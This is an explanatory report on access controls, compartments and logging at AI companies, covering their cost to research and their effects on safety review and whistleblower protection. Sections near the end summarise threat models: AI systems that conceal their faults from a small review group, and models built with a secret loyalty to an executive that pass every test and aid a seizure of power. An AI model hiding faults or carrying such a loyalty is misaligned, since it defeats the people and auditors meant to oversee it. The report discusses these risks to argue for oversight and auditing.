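xAI used some of these materials against OpenAI. According to Beck Reed Riden, it attached employment agreements and the order against Li to its complaint to support its claim that it had protected its secrets. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* lists background checks, encrypted devices and a dedicated security team among xAI's measures. All are sensible, but none limits how much code an authorised engineer can copy.

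Rules that a company doesn't follow can hurt its case. If its policy requires a label on every confidential document and half have none, the defence can argue that the unlabelled half wasn't secret. A company may be better off with a few labels that staff use correctly than with an elaborate scheme that they ignore. Removing the restrictions on anything it has published also makes the remaining ones easier to defend.

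### Thefts that never reach a court

These cases are a poor guide to how insiders usually take research, because the public hears of a theft only if the company notices it, gathers enough evidence to identify someone, and decides that a public case is worth the embarrassment. A company may prefer to settle privately, especially if a trial would reveal how many people had access to its secrets.

Cases in which an insider copies large numbers of files are much more likely to become public than cases in which an insider remembers a method or describes it over the phone. Suppose that 50 insiders take research in a year. Ten copy files in bulk, and half of those cases become public. The other 40 take a little at a time, mostly by memory, and only 2 per cent of those cases become public. On average, the public would learn of 5 bulk copiers and 0.8 of the others. Bulk copying would make up 86 per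 cent of known cases but only 20 per cent of all cases.

The rates are invented, but the direction of the error is probably right. RAND's experts ranked recruitment, coercion and loose talk as the greatest dangers to algorithmic insights, yet none is the central accusation in these cases. The experts may have overestimated these dangers, or such thefts may rarely leave records that a company can use in court.

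Employees who leave are also overrepresented in the known cases, because a resignation gives the company a reason to check what they copied, and a new job at a rival gives it a reason to sue. The company has neither reason when an insider stays for ten years and passes on a little each month. Ding might have escaped notice for longer if he had not pitched his company at a conference under his own name.

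The same filters hide the successes of preventive controls. No court case results when permissions keep a curious engineer out of a repository, or when a compartment keeps a future thief from learning that a project exists. Logs appear in these cases more often than compartments do, partly because logs are useful after a theft, while compartments mainly help prevent one. Counting court cases would therefore overstate the importance of logs and understate that of compartments.

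## What the controls cost researchers

A company that restricts access to its research also slows some of its own work. Researchers lose small amounts of time, for example by waiting an afternoon for access to a repository or repeating an experiment that another team has already run. Because these losses are small and scattered, nobody adds them up, and no AI company appears to have published a total.

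### Hours lost to waiting

Waiting for access is the easiest cost to estimate. Take a company with 500 researchers, each working 40 hours a week, and assume that once a week each of them needs something they can't open. If every blocked request costs three hours of work, the company loses

500 × 1 × 3 = 1,500 hours

out of 20,000, or 7.5 per cent. It might as well employ 37 fewer researchers.

The three hours are the working time lost, which can be much less than the wait. A researcher who waits two days for approval usually has other work to do, but she loses the time it takes to write the request, follow up with the approver and get back into the interrupted work. The table shows how the total changes with the number of requests and the time lost on each.

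| Change | Blocked requests a week | Hours lost on each | Hours lost a week | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 7.5% |
| Pre-approved roles cover 70% of requests | 150 | 3 | 450 | 2.3% |
| Approvers answer sooner | 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.5% |
| Both | 150 | 1 | 150 | 0.8% |
| Every request needs a second approver, who adds an hour | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 10% |

Approvers lose time too. At ten minutes each, 500 requests a week take 83 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Much of that time comes from senior researchers, because they are the people who can judge whether a request makes sense.

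Pre-approved roles and faster answers to access requests save about the same number of hours, but pre-approved roles can increase the risk of a breach because they let people in before they ask. If a role raises the number of people who can read a training recipe from 30 to 100, and each has the 0.5 per cent yearly risk of compromise assumed earlier, the yearly chance of a breach rises from 14 to 39 per cent. Answering requests faster adds no readers. Roles therefore suit shared tools and older code, and a company that wants to save time on its most valuable repositories should pay for quicker approvers.

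An average also doesn't show how much a single project is delayed. If a project needs ten permissions one after another and each takes two working days, it can finish four weeks late, even if its members do other useful work while they wait. A company racing a competitor to release a model may care more about the four-week delay than about the lost hours.

### Costs that leave no record

A blocked request leaves a record in a system, but the controls also prevent work without leaving a record, because researchers don't ask for things they don't know exist.

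The most obvious drawback of these controls is duplicated work. When a company hides a failed experiment from its own teams as well as from competitors, its teams will repeat the failure. If eight teams would each try an idea that takes two weeks to disprove, sharing the first result saves 14 team-weeks and the computing power the other seven teams would have used.

Errors last longer when fewer people can see the work. A mistake in how a team measures its results may be obvious to a colleague outside the team who made the same one last year, but not to the people who wrote the code. Adding reviewers from inside the compartment helps less than expected because they share the team's assumptions.

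Some ideas come from combining two pieces of work whose owners had no reason to think them related. In the earlier example of 150 people split into five groups of 30, only 2,175 of the 11,175 possible pairs are in the same group, so the split stops about 80 per cent of pairs from discussing details. Most of those pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would, as need to know requires before access is granted.

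New employees learn by reading what others have built. If a newcomer has to request each repository by name, a colleague must first take time to tell her which ones matter. Someone also has to maintain the compartments by checking lists, giving briefings and redrawing boundaries. If a company has 20 compartments and each takes half a day a week from its owner, that comes to 80 hours a week, or 0.4 per cent of the 20,000. This is small compared with the time lost to waiting, but it falls on the same senior people.

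Finally, people behave differently when they know someone may examine what they read. The detection software described earlier flags employees who open files outside their usual work, which both thieves and curious researchers do. A researcher who has had to explain why she opened another team's results may not look next time, and the company could miss a useful finding.

### What OpenAI's staff described

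The most direct evidence from an AI company comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had been tightening its security since 2024. It sped this up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* reported that OpenAI called the changes part of a broader investment and denied that any one incident had caused them.

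The "tents" were strictest around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry. McKay wrote in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, and that some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* said the restrictions frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

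One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". The person said OpenAI later began letting more staff see the work they needed without showing them everything else, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

This suggests that part of the cost came from how OpenAI first drew the boundaries. If admission to a project reveals all of it, its owner has good reason to refuse someone who needs only one fact, and that person has to work without it. OpenAI kept the tents but seems to have dealt with the problem by dividing access more finely.

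The evidence is thin because these outlets all drew on the same article, so their agreement confirms nothing, and none gives a number. The people quoted had felt the restrictions every week but could not see any theft the restrictions prevented. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scanners, offline computers and a rule that blocks outside connections unless someone approves them, any of which could also have slowed people down. The research delays that OpenAI reported in August 2026 came from controls on its models, not on its staff.

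Anthropic adopted a similar policy when it was much smaller. In a 2023 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked Amodei how the company had kept its designs from leaking. Amodei said that Anthropic had discovered ways to make training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers, and told people about each one only if they needed to know. This meant that very few people could leak all of them, although more could leak one. The company had introduced these measures over the previous few months, and Amodei urged its competitors to do the same.

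He added that a company of 1,000 people where everyone knows every secret is certain to contain a leaker and a spy. He was speaking figuratively, but if each of 1,000 people with access has a one in 200 chance of causing a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 99 per cent. His answer covered leaks but not the policy's effect on research. Such a policy probably hurts a company of about 150 people, the size he mentioned, less than a large one, because most of the staff know one another and can find out whom to ask.

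### What security experts disagreed about

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the RAND experts who rated protections for algorithmic insights disagreed strongly about measures that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration or company culture. The experts generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would do such harm. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the harm for a particular company.

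The price goes up sharply with each security level:

- **ISL1 and ISL2** add very little to the daily burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier companies may already meet them.
- **ISL3** brings constraints that staff will notice, such as clean-desk rules and limits on copying text between programs. Defence contractors already work in roughly this way.
- **ISL4** reaches into private life. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit what they publish for review and work remotely only from approved places.
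- **ISL5** forbids remote work on protected insights altogether and may require staff to live on site. The restrictions stay in force even when systems fail and someone urgently needs access.

Protecting research insights disrupts work more than protecting model weights to the same level, because it requires restricting what people carry, write and talk about.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these burdens but don't estimate them in hours or money. Their worksheets asked about attacks and defences, and only one of the 20 experts was listed under AI research. The panel therefore had good grounds for saying that ISL4 would reshape a company, but little basis for estimating how much research the company would lose. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, knew how the controls affected their work but could only guess at the danger.

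### Los Alamos

The best-known argument over secrecy and research took place in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, held regular colloquia where scientific staff heard about problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquia but tolerated them.

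The most quoted evidence for Oppenheimer's side comes from Richard Feynman, then a young physicist. In his talk *Los Alamos From Below*, he said he had not yet finished his degree and "worried about no big decisions". He took charge of a group whose members ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. According to Shortform's *Richard Feynman, The Manhattan Project, and a New World*, a summary of his recollections, he pleaded for permission to tell them, and once he had, their output rose tenfold and they worked out how to run several problems through the machines at once.

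Templeton, writing for the laboratory's own website, says the time for an implosion calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a little more than a fourfold gain. This is compatible with the tenfold increase in problems finished, because a group can run two or three problems at the same time.

The evidence doesn't show that the explanation caused the whole gain. The group had a new leader at the same time, there was no comparison group, and the figure of ten comes from a man recalling his own success decades later. He also mainly told the group the purpose of their work. Researchers at an AI company already know they are helping to build a better model, so the same explanation would help them less. It might help more with engineers who keep a codeword project's computers running and know the project only as ALPINE.

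Secrecy can also lead to errors. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* records that Feynman spent a short time at Oak Ridge, the uranium separation plant in Tennessee, to help its staff with safety. In his telling, the people who stored the uranium didn't know what it was for, and so didn't know that a much smaller quantity can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. Because of the secrecy, they didn't know there was a danger to ask about. Research compartments at an AI company rarely hide a physical hazard of this kind, but they can lead to similar errors when a team builds on a result without knowing the conditions under which it fails.

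Openness at Los Alamos also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments might have limited what he learned about other groups' work, but they would not have kept him from the theory of implosion, because he was assigned to work on it.

Los Alamos could hold its colloquia partly because staff lived on an isolated site and censors read their mail. Even so, Feynman amused himself by slipping out through the fence and walking back in at the gate, and by opening colleagues' locked cabinets. An AI company whose staff go home each evening to a city full of competitors would take a greater risk than Oppenheimer did if it held similar colloquia, unless it accepted something like the on-site housing of ISL5.

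### Patents, shared code and a factory

Later studies measured some of these effects with better methods, though in settings further from an AI laboratory.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) examines secrecy orders that the US patent office imposed during the Second World War. The orders covered more than 11,000 patent applications and barred inventors from freely disclosing or selling their inventions. The office cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared affected inventions and firms with unaffected ones and found that secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, made the hidden inventions harder to turn into products, and led firms to patent less in the affected fields for years afterwards. The orders also appear to have kept the technology out of public view.

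This is good evidence that people build less on work they can't see. The size of the effect can't be applied to an AI company, because the secrecy orders hid inventions from the whole country, while a need-to-know team hides an insight from a few hundred colleagues. But those colleagues are the only people who could lawfully have built on it, since the company wouldn't have told anyone else.

Google's shared code repository is a closer comparison. In *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), Google engineers Potvin and Levenberg explained that when almost any engineer can read nearly all the code, teams can reuse each other's work without asking, and one person can fix a fault across the company in a single change. The article defends their own employer's system and doesn't compare it with how Google would have worked under a different one.

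For *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository* (2018), Jaspan and colleagues surveyed Google engineers who had worked both with a single shared repository and with separate ones for each project, and checked the answers against logs from the engineers' tools. The engineers valued being able to see the whole codebase, mainly because it let them find code to reuse and examples of how to use it. They also said separate repositories had better access control and stability.

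Both works are relevant to duplicated effort and slow onboarding. They measured what engineers prefer and how they use their tools, so they don't show how much output a company loses when it closes part of its code. Most of the benefit of open code comes from ordinary shared code, such as libraries and testing tools. A company could leave that code open and close only the small part that contains its training methods, as Google did with its most important algorithms.

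The best-known experiment on the effect of being watched took place in a mobile phone factory in southern China. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein first had students take jobs on the production lines. They found that workers had invented quicker ways to do their tasks but hid them whenever a manager could see, because explaining them was more trouble than following the rules. Bernstein then put curtains around some of the lines. Those lines produced 10 to 15 per cent more, and the improvement lasted.

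The curtains hid the workers from passing managers but not from one another, and the factory could still count the phones. An access log is less intrusive than a manager watching in person, because it records that a researcher opened a repository but not how she worked in it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against logs themselves, but it is a reason not to use them to judge how people work. If managers start asking why someone read so few files on Tuesday, researchers will change what they do to suit the log, much as hospital staff responded to access rules by making overrides routine. The log will then also be less useful for security. A company can avoid this by letting only the security team read the log and by forbidding its use in performance reviews.

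### Whether the secrets are worth it

The argument for accepting these burdens is that a team can often make up a lost afternoon, but a company can't take back an insight once a competitor has it. The company may never even find out why its lead has shrunk.

That argument assumes that the company has secrets worth taking. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders, who write for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubt that it does. Buck, the lead author, works outside the frontier companies and guessed that joining one would tell him about as much as immediately learning everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he did not run a proper survey.

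Their main reason is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If the leading companies had many powerful techniques that nobody else knew, the gap should be wider. Buck and Anders acknowledge that open-weight developers have probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones, which makes the gap between the models look smaller than the gap between the underlying methods. This also means that a rival can get some of the benefit of a secret by training on the finished model's output, which no internal access control prevents.

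The 2.5 months measure how useful inside knowledge would be to Buck in making AI safer, not its commercial value. He ranked new training methods and model designs as the least useful kind for that purpose, though they would be the most useful kind to a competitor. The exceptions he lists include o1, whose existence OpenAI kept from the public for about ten months. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew its method, reinforcement learning with a written chain of reasoning.

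He also mentions that researchers at these companies sometimes tell him, unprompted, what looks like important proprietary information. This supports the RAND experts' worry about loose talk. It also complicates his argument, since companies may have few secrets partly because they keep them badly. If so, stricter controls would make the protected information more valuable.

Even a lead of 2.5 months can be worth a lot. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a rival that gains 2.5 months needs

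1 − 2^(−2.5/8) ≈ 19 per cent

less computing power to match it. On a training run that costs $1 billion, that is a saving of about $190 million. This is a generous estimate of what one theft would yield. The eight-month rate describes language models up to 2023, and a thief usually gets one insight and not everything that a company knows.

The cost of the controls can be put in the same units. If a company loses 7.5 per cent of its research time and its progress slows in proportion, a year's work takes

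12 / 0.925 ≈ 13 months.

The company would fall behind by a month every year to protect a lead of perhaps two or three months, which is not worthwhile unless a theft would otherwise be likely. With pre-approved roles and faster approval, the loss was 0.75 per cent. This delays a year's work by about three days, which is worth accepting for the protection. Progress may slow by less than these figures imply, because AI research is often limited by computing power as well as by staff. But the figures leave out duplicated work, missed errors and lost ideas.

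The balance between security and research speed will change if AI systems take over more of the research. Buck and Anders expect inside information to become much more important, because more would happen each month, and the leading company to become more secretive. Delays would also hold up more work. An AI agent that could finish an experiment in an hour could run many in the two days it might wait for a person to approve its access.

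### Lowering the price

A company can reduce the burden on researchers most by protecting less. It can sort its material by how much a competitor would gain from it and leave most of its code, tools and older results open to all its researchers. If it puts strict controls on five recipes and light ones on everything else, most researchers will rarely be refused access. It should also check its list against what other companies have published. OpenAI apparently overestimated what its rivals knew, and a company could just as easily underestimate it and guard something that everyone knows.

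A directory can reduce duplicated work without revealing methods. It might list each project's general subject, a contact person, and short notes on ideas that failed, such as "tried in March on small models, no gain". For the few projects whose existence is secret, the company can appoint a coordinator who knows about all of them and warns teams that are about to repeat each other's work.

A small group of experienced researchers can review several compartments for errors and missed connections. One compromised reviewer could leak everything in those compartments, so the group should have three members rather than 30. Reviewers can read the material on a company machine in a supervised room, so they don't need to keep a copy.

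OpenAI's staff complained that they were given either everything or nothing. Narrow answers avoid this, and a compartment can provide them through sanitized summaries or by running the secret recipe as a service. Both take work to prepare, so they are most useful when many people ask similar questions, and the compartment's owner should keep each summary and reuse it. A lab can also tell everyone whose work supports a project what the project is for, without showing them its methods. This reveals little, and it is the easiest part of Feynman's story to copy.

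Access requests need a deadline as well as an approver. The company might promise an answer within an hour for ordinary repositories, with a deputy on duty when the owner is away. It should also record how often approvers refuse. In the first example, 500 requests take up 1,500 hours a week. If approvers refuse ten of them, the company loses 150 hours of research for each refusal. This could still be worthwhile for a repository that holds a $190 million recipe, especially since having to give a reason deters some people from asking. It is clearly not worthwhile for a repository of plotting tools, which the company should open.

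A company could also directly measure how much the controls hinder research. It could introduce new compartments in a random order and compare teams that already have them with teams that are still waiting, much as the restaurants in the theft study received their monitoring software at different times. Closing all repositories on one day would teach the company little, because too much else changes in AI research from month to month. Useful measures would include the time from an idea to its first result, the number of experiments that repeat earlier ones, and how long a new employee takes to make a first contribution. With only 20 or 30 teams, the comparison would miss small effects, but it could detect a loss of the size that OpenAI's staff described.

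## Effects on safety work and on reporting misconduct

When security controls slow a company's research, the company itself bears most of the loss. But if those controls also hide a dangerous model or a reckless decision from staff who would have objected, people outside the company may be harmed too.

### Fewer people to notice a danger

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this objection in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expected a company that built AGI to hide it for some months, and guessed that the public already heard about new frontier capabilities three to nine months after they first existed. Tighter internal silos and AI systems that took over research from human staff would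 help keep the secret.

Only a few dozen people would then be judging whether the system could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. These officials and executives would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, under leaders who believed nothing was wrong. Some faults would lead a system to conceal them, so a small, hurried group could easily miss them.

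He had once favoured secrecy because he feared that openness would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was kept from the American public. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is stronger for states than for companies, because a competitor in California has no intelligence service and secrecy may still work against it.

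The formula that gave the chance of a leak also gives the chance of a warning. Suppose that each person who can see a project has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular danger and reporting it. Among 1,000 people, somebody almost certainly will. Among 30, the chance is

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and even 45 per cent may be too high, because members of one team share assumptions and a manager. Whatever the true figures, each reader a company removes to prevent theft is one fewer person who might raise the alarm.

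### Exclusive access and seizures of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers deliberate abuse of AI. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and staff, any of whom may refuse. A single leader could replace them with obedient AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking.

An executive could demand exclusive access to the most capable system on security grounds and then use it to prepare a coup. The executive could also order AI researchers to build a secret loyalty to him into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. A compartment with very few human members would help hide either plan, since nobody outside it would expect to know what it was doing.

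Even so, Forethought recommends many of the same controls that companies use against thieves. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code that goes into a model. The company should hash the weights as soon as training ends and store the hash in several safe places, so that a later check would reveal tampering. These controls must also bind senior executives, whom Forethought regards as the most serious insider threat. It therefore objects to rules that divide the staff but exempt executives.

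They concede that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they still expect some benefit because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1* doubted that AI would leap ahead so suddenly and expected a lot of competition. Competition would make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming lead, though Forethought considers the risk serious even with several well-matched companies.

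### Keeping methods secret and capabilities open

A company can hide how it trained a model and still tell people what the model can do. Kokotajlo's own compromise depends on this. The company would keep its weights secret, but once its systems reached a set score on certain tests, it would publish the results of its best internal models. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its work does not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case online without asking permission.

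A company can set up its compartments the same way, keeping research techniques within them but sharing the results of safety tests with everyone who has to judge the risk.

Openness about capabilities still helps rivals, who learn that a task is worth attempting when they hear that a system can do it. Thieves would also take over some of the 10,000 accounts. Part of the plan would be incompatible with the strictest security levels, since at ISL4 the company reviews what its staff publish.

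Auditors also can't judge a model only by what it can do, because a model with a secret loyalty might pass every test. Forethought therefore wants them to see the model's internal workings, training data and training code, along with the history of changes to that code and the relevant logs. This means someone independent of the project has to see its methods as well as the model's capabilities.

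California's SB 53 requires some public disclosure, but amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from those rules, according to a legislative analysis for the California Assembly. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The office therefore learns of the risks, but outside researchers can't check the reasoning.

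### Reading in safety staff and auditors

The people most likely to recognise a danger are few, so admitting them costs little security. Suppose that two safety specialists join a compartment of 30, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the danger and reporting it. The chance of a warning rises from 45 per cent to

1 − 0.98^30 × 0.5^2 ≈ 86 per cent.

If each specialist also has the 0.5 per cent yearly risk of compromise assumed earlier, the chance of a breach rises from 14.0 to 14.8 per cent. Opening the project to 1,000 people would make both a warning and a breach nearly certain.

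A company can give safety specialists access by default from the day a compartment opens, and require the compartment's owner to justify any exclusion to the board in writing. Read-only access lets the specialists inspect the work without being able to sabotage it. They should report to someone other than the project's head, who may want to release the model quickly.

Each compartment needs its own pair, because one pair with access to everything could leak everything. But some dangers appear only when a company combines two projects, such as a more capable model and a tool that lets it act without supervision. A coordinator can look for these dangers by reading each pair's findings about capabilities and risks, without seeing the recipes.

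Outside auditors have less reason than internal ones to protect a manager's deadline. Anthropic, for example, has given METR employee-level access. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that internal teams do the deeper audit and external teams do a more limited check. This arrangement is weaker because the internal team works for the executives it might have to accuse.

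A legal duty to report would strengthen an auditor's position. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would create one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The draft is at an early stage and would override some state laws on the same subjects.

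### How logs can expose or protect a whistleblower

Someone who suspects a model is dangerous may open files outside her usual work, copy a few and contact an outsider. A thief does the same, and detection software can't distinguish their motives. Kokotajlo's article for the AI Futures Project lists finding leakers as one way a security team might want to use AGI.

Compartments make a whistleblower easier to identify for the same reason they make a leak easier to trace. She can leave identifying details out of an anonymous complaint, but then investigators have less information about the danger.

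Tamper-evident logs can also help an employee who reports misconduct. If an executive denies having seen her warning, the log may show that he opened it. If the company later fires her, a record of who searched her activity, and when, may show that somebody was trying to identify the complainant, though the log of her own activity may instead show that she had copied 40 unrelated repositories.

Logs restrain leaders only if those leaders can't switch them off or decide who reads them. An outside witness who holds the tree heads can show that somebody altered the log, but can't see what an executive did. Someone independent of management also needs the power to read the entries.

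### Who may query the log

A company could encrypt the identifying details in its log and split the key among the head of security, an independent board member and an outside custodian, such as an accounting firm. Any two of them could unlock a record, so the head of security could not search for a critic alone or block a search of his own activity or the chief executive's. Detection software would run on entries that show a code instead of a name.

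| Query | Who must agree | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| The name behind a routine alert | Head of security and custodian | Board member, each month; the employee, when the inquiry ends |
| Everyone who opened a leaked document | Head of security and board member, after a lawyer checks that the leak was not a protected report | Custodian, at once; people whose names were unlocked, when the inquiry ends |
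| Records about an executive or the head of security | Board member and custodian | Other directors, except anyone under investigation |
| The record of past queries | Board member and custodian, who give it to an outside auditor every quarter | The board |

Each keyholder needs a deputy, since a company of 5,000 people could easily have several alerts a day. The company should also ban any search meant to identify the author of a protected report.

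This arrangement has weaknesses. A chief executive may have chosen the supposedly independent board member, and the custodian becomes another insider who can help reveal which projects matter. An executive can also ask an engineer to open a file for him, which leaves only the engineer's name in the log. Access requests should therefore state who asked for the work, although an engineer who fears his boss may leave that out.

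### What whistleblower rules cover

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against broad confidentiality agreements. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

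SB 53 fills part of that gap. The section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month and brief officers and directors every quarter. They need not brief an officer or director whom a report accuses.

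LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several limits:

- **People.** The rule on catastrophic risk covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety staff, but courts may have to decide who else qualifies. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection.
- **Harm.** The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. A cyberattack that a person directs an AI to carry out does not count, however large.
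- **Anonymity.** An employee may use the internal channel in good faith. If the company then identifies and punishes her, she has a claim under this section only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.
- **Penalty.** The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. The employee can also sue.

The first limit weakens outside audits, because an evaluator may see more of a compartment than most employees do but have less protection. A company can promise evaluators the missing protection by contract. The third limit makes restrictions on log searches especially important, because a search could expose someone the section doesn't protect.

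Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the law. "Illusion" is too strong, because every employee in California can still report suspected violations of law to the government, and these now include a developer's false statements about its safety framework.

Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily resolve the dispute. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

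The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, former staff and, as LawAI points out, family members. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, so reports of a danger that breaks no rule may not be covered. In the United States, a federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI dangers or security weaknesses. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

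Companies can do more than the law requires. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and a way to bring complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to the board.

### Reports that cross a compartment boundary

SB 53 has no rule about compartments. Whether the law protects a report depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. Suppose a safety researcher in ALPINE has reasonable cause to believe that its model poses a catastrophic risk.

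| Whom she tells | Does SB 53's catastrophic-risk rule protect her? |
|---|---|
| California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes |
| Her own manager, who is not in ALPINE | Yes |
| A safety colleague in SUMMIT with authority to investigate | Yes, if the colleague is also a covered employee |
| Chen, who works on data in SUMMIT | Probably not |
| A journalist | No |

An ALPINE engineer with no safety responsibilities might not qualify unless he was reporting a violation of law. This is another reason to put safety staff in every compartment.

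The rule protects the act of reporting but doesn't cover how the employee obtained the information. If Chen used the mistake in the night rota's permissions to collect evidence from ALPINE's repository, the company could argue that it was punishing her for the unauthorised reading. A court would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The EU directive is clearer on this point because it shields a qualifying reporter from liability for obtaining the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

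Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting at ISL2, where staff must be able to raise security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This covers an employee who reports an executive for bypassing access rules, but it may not cover one who reports a dangerous model. At ISL3, each compartment's confidentiality agreement sets consequences for unauthorised disclosure to other compartments, and their description of these agreements mentions no exception for protected reports.

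A company should write that exception into every agreement and name the people who may receive a report, so that employees don't have to guess whether asking for help breaks the rules. At least one of those people should already belong to the compartment, and another should work outside the project's chain of command. The company should also tell staff which incidents it has reported to the state. LawAI notes that employees may go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the company missed its reporting deadline, and employees outside the relevant compartment have no other way to know that the company met it.
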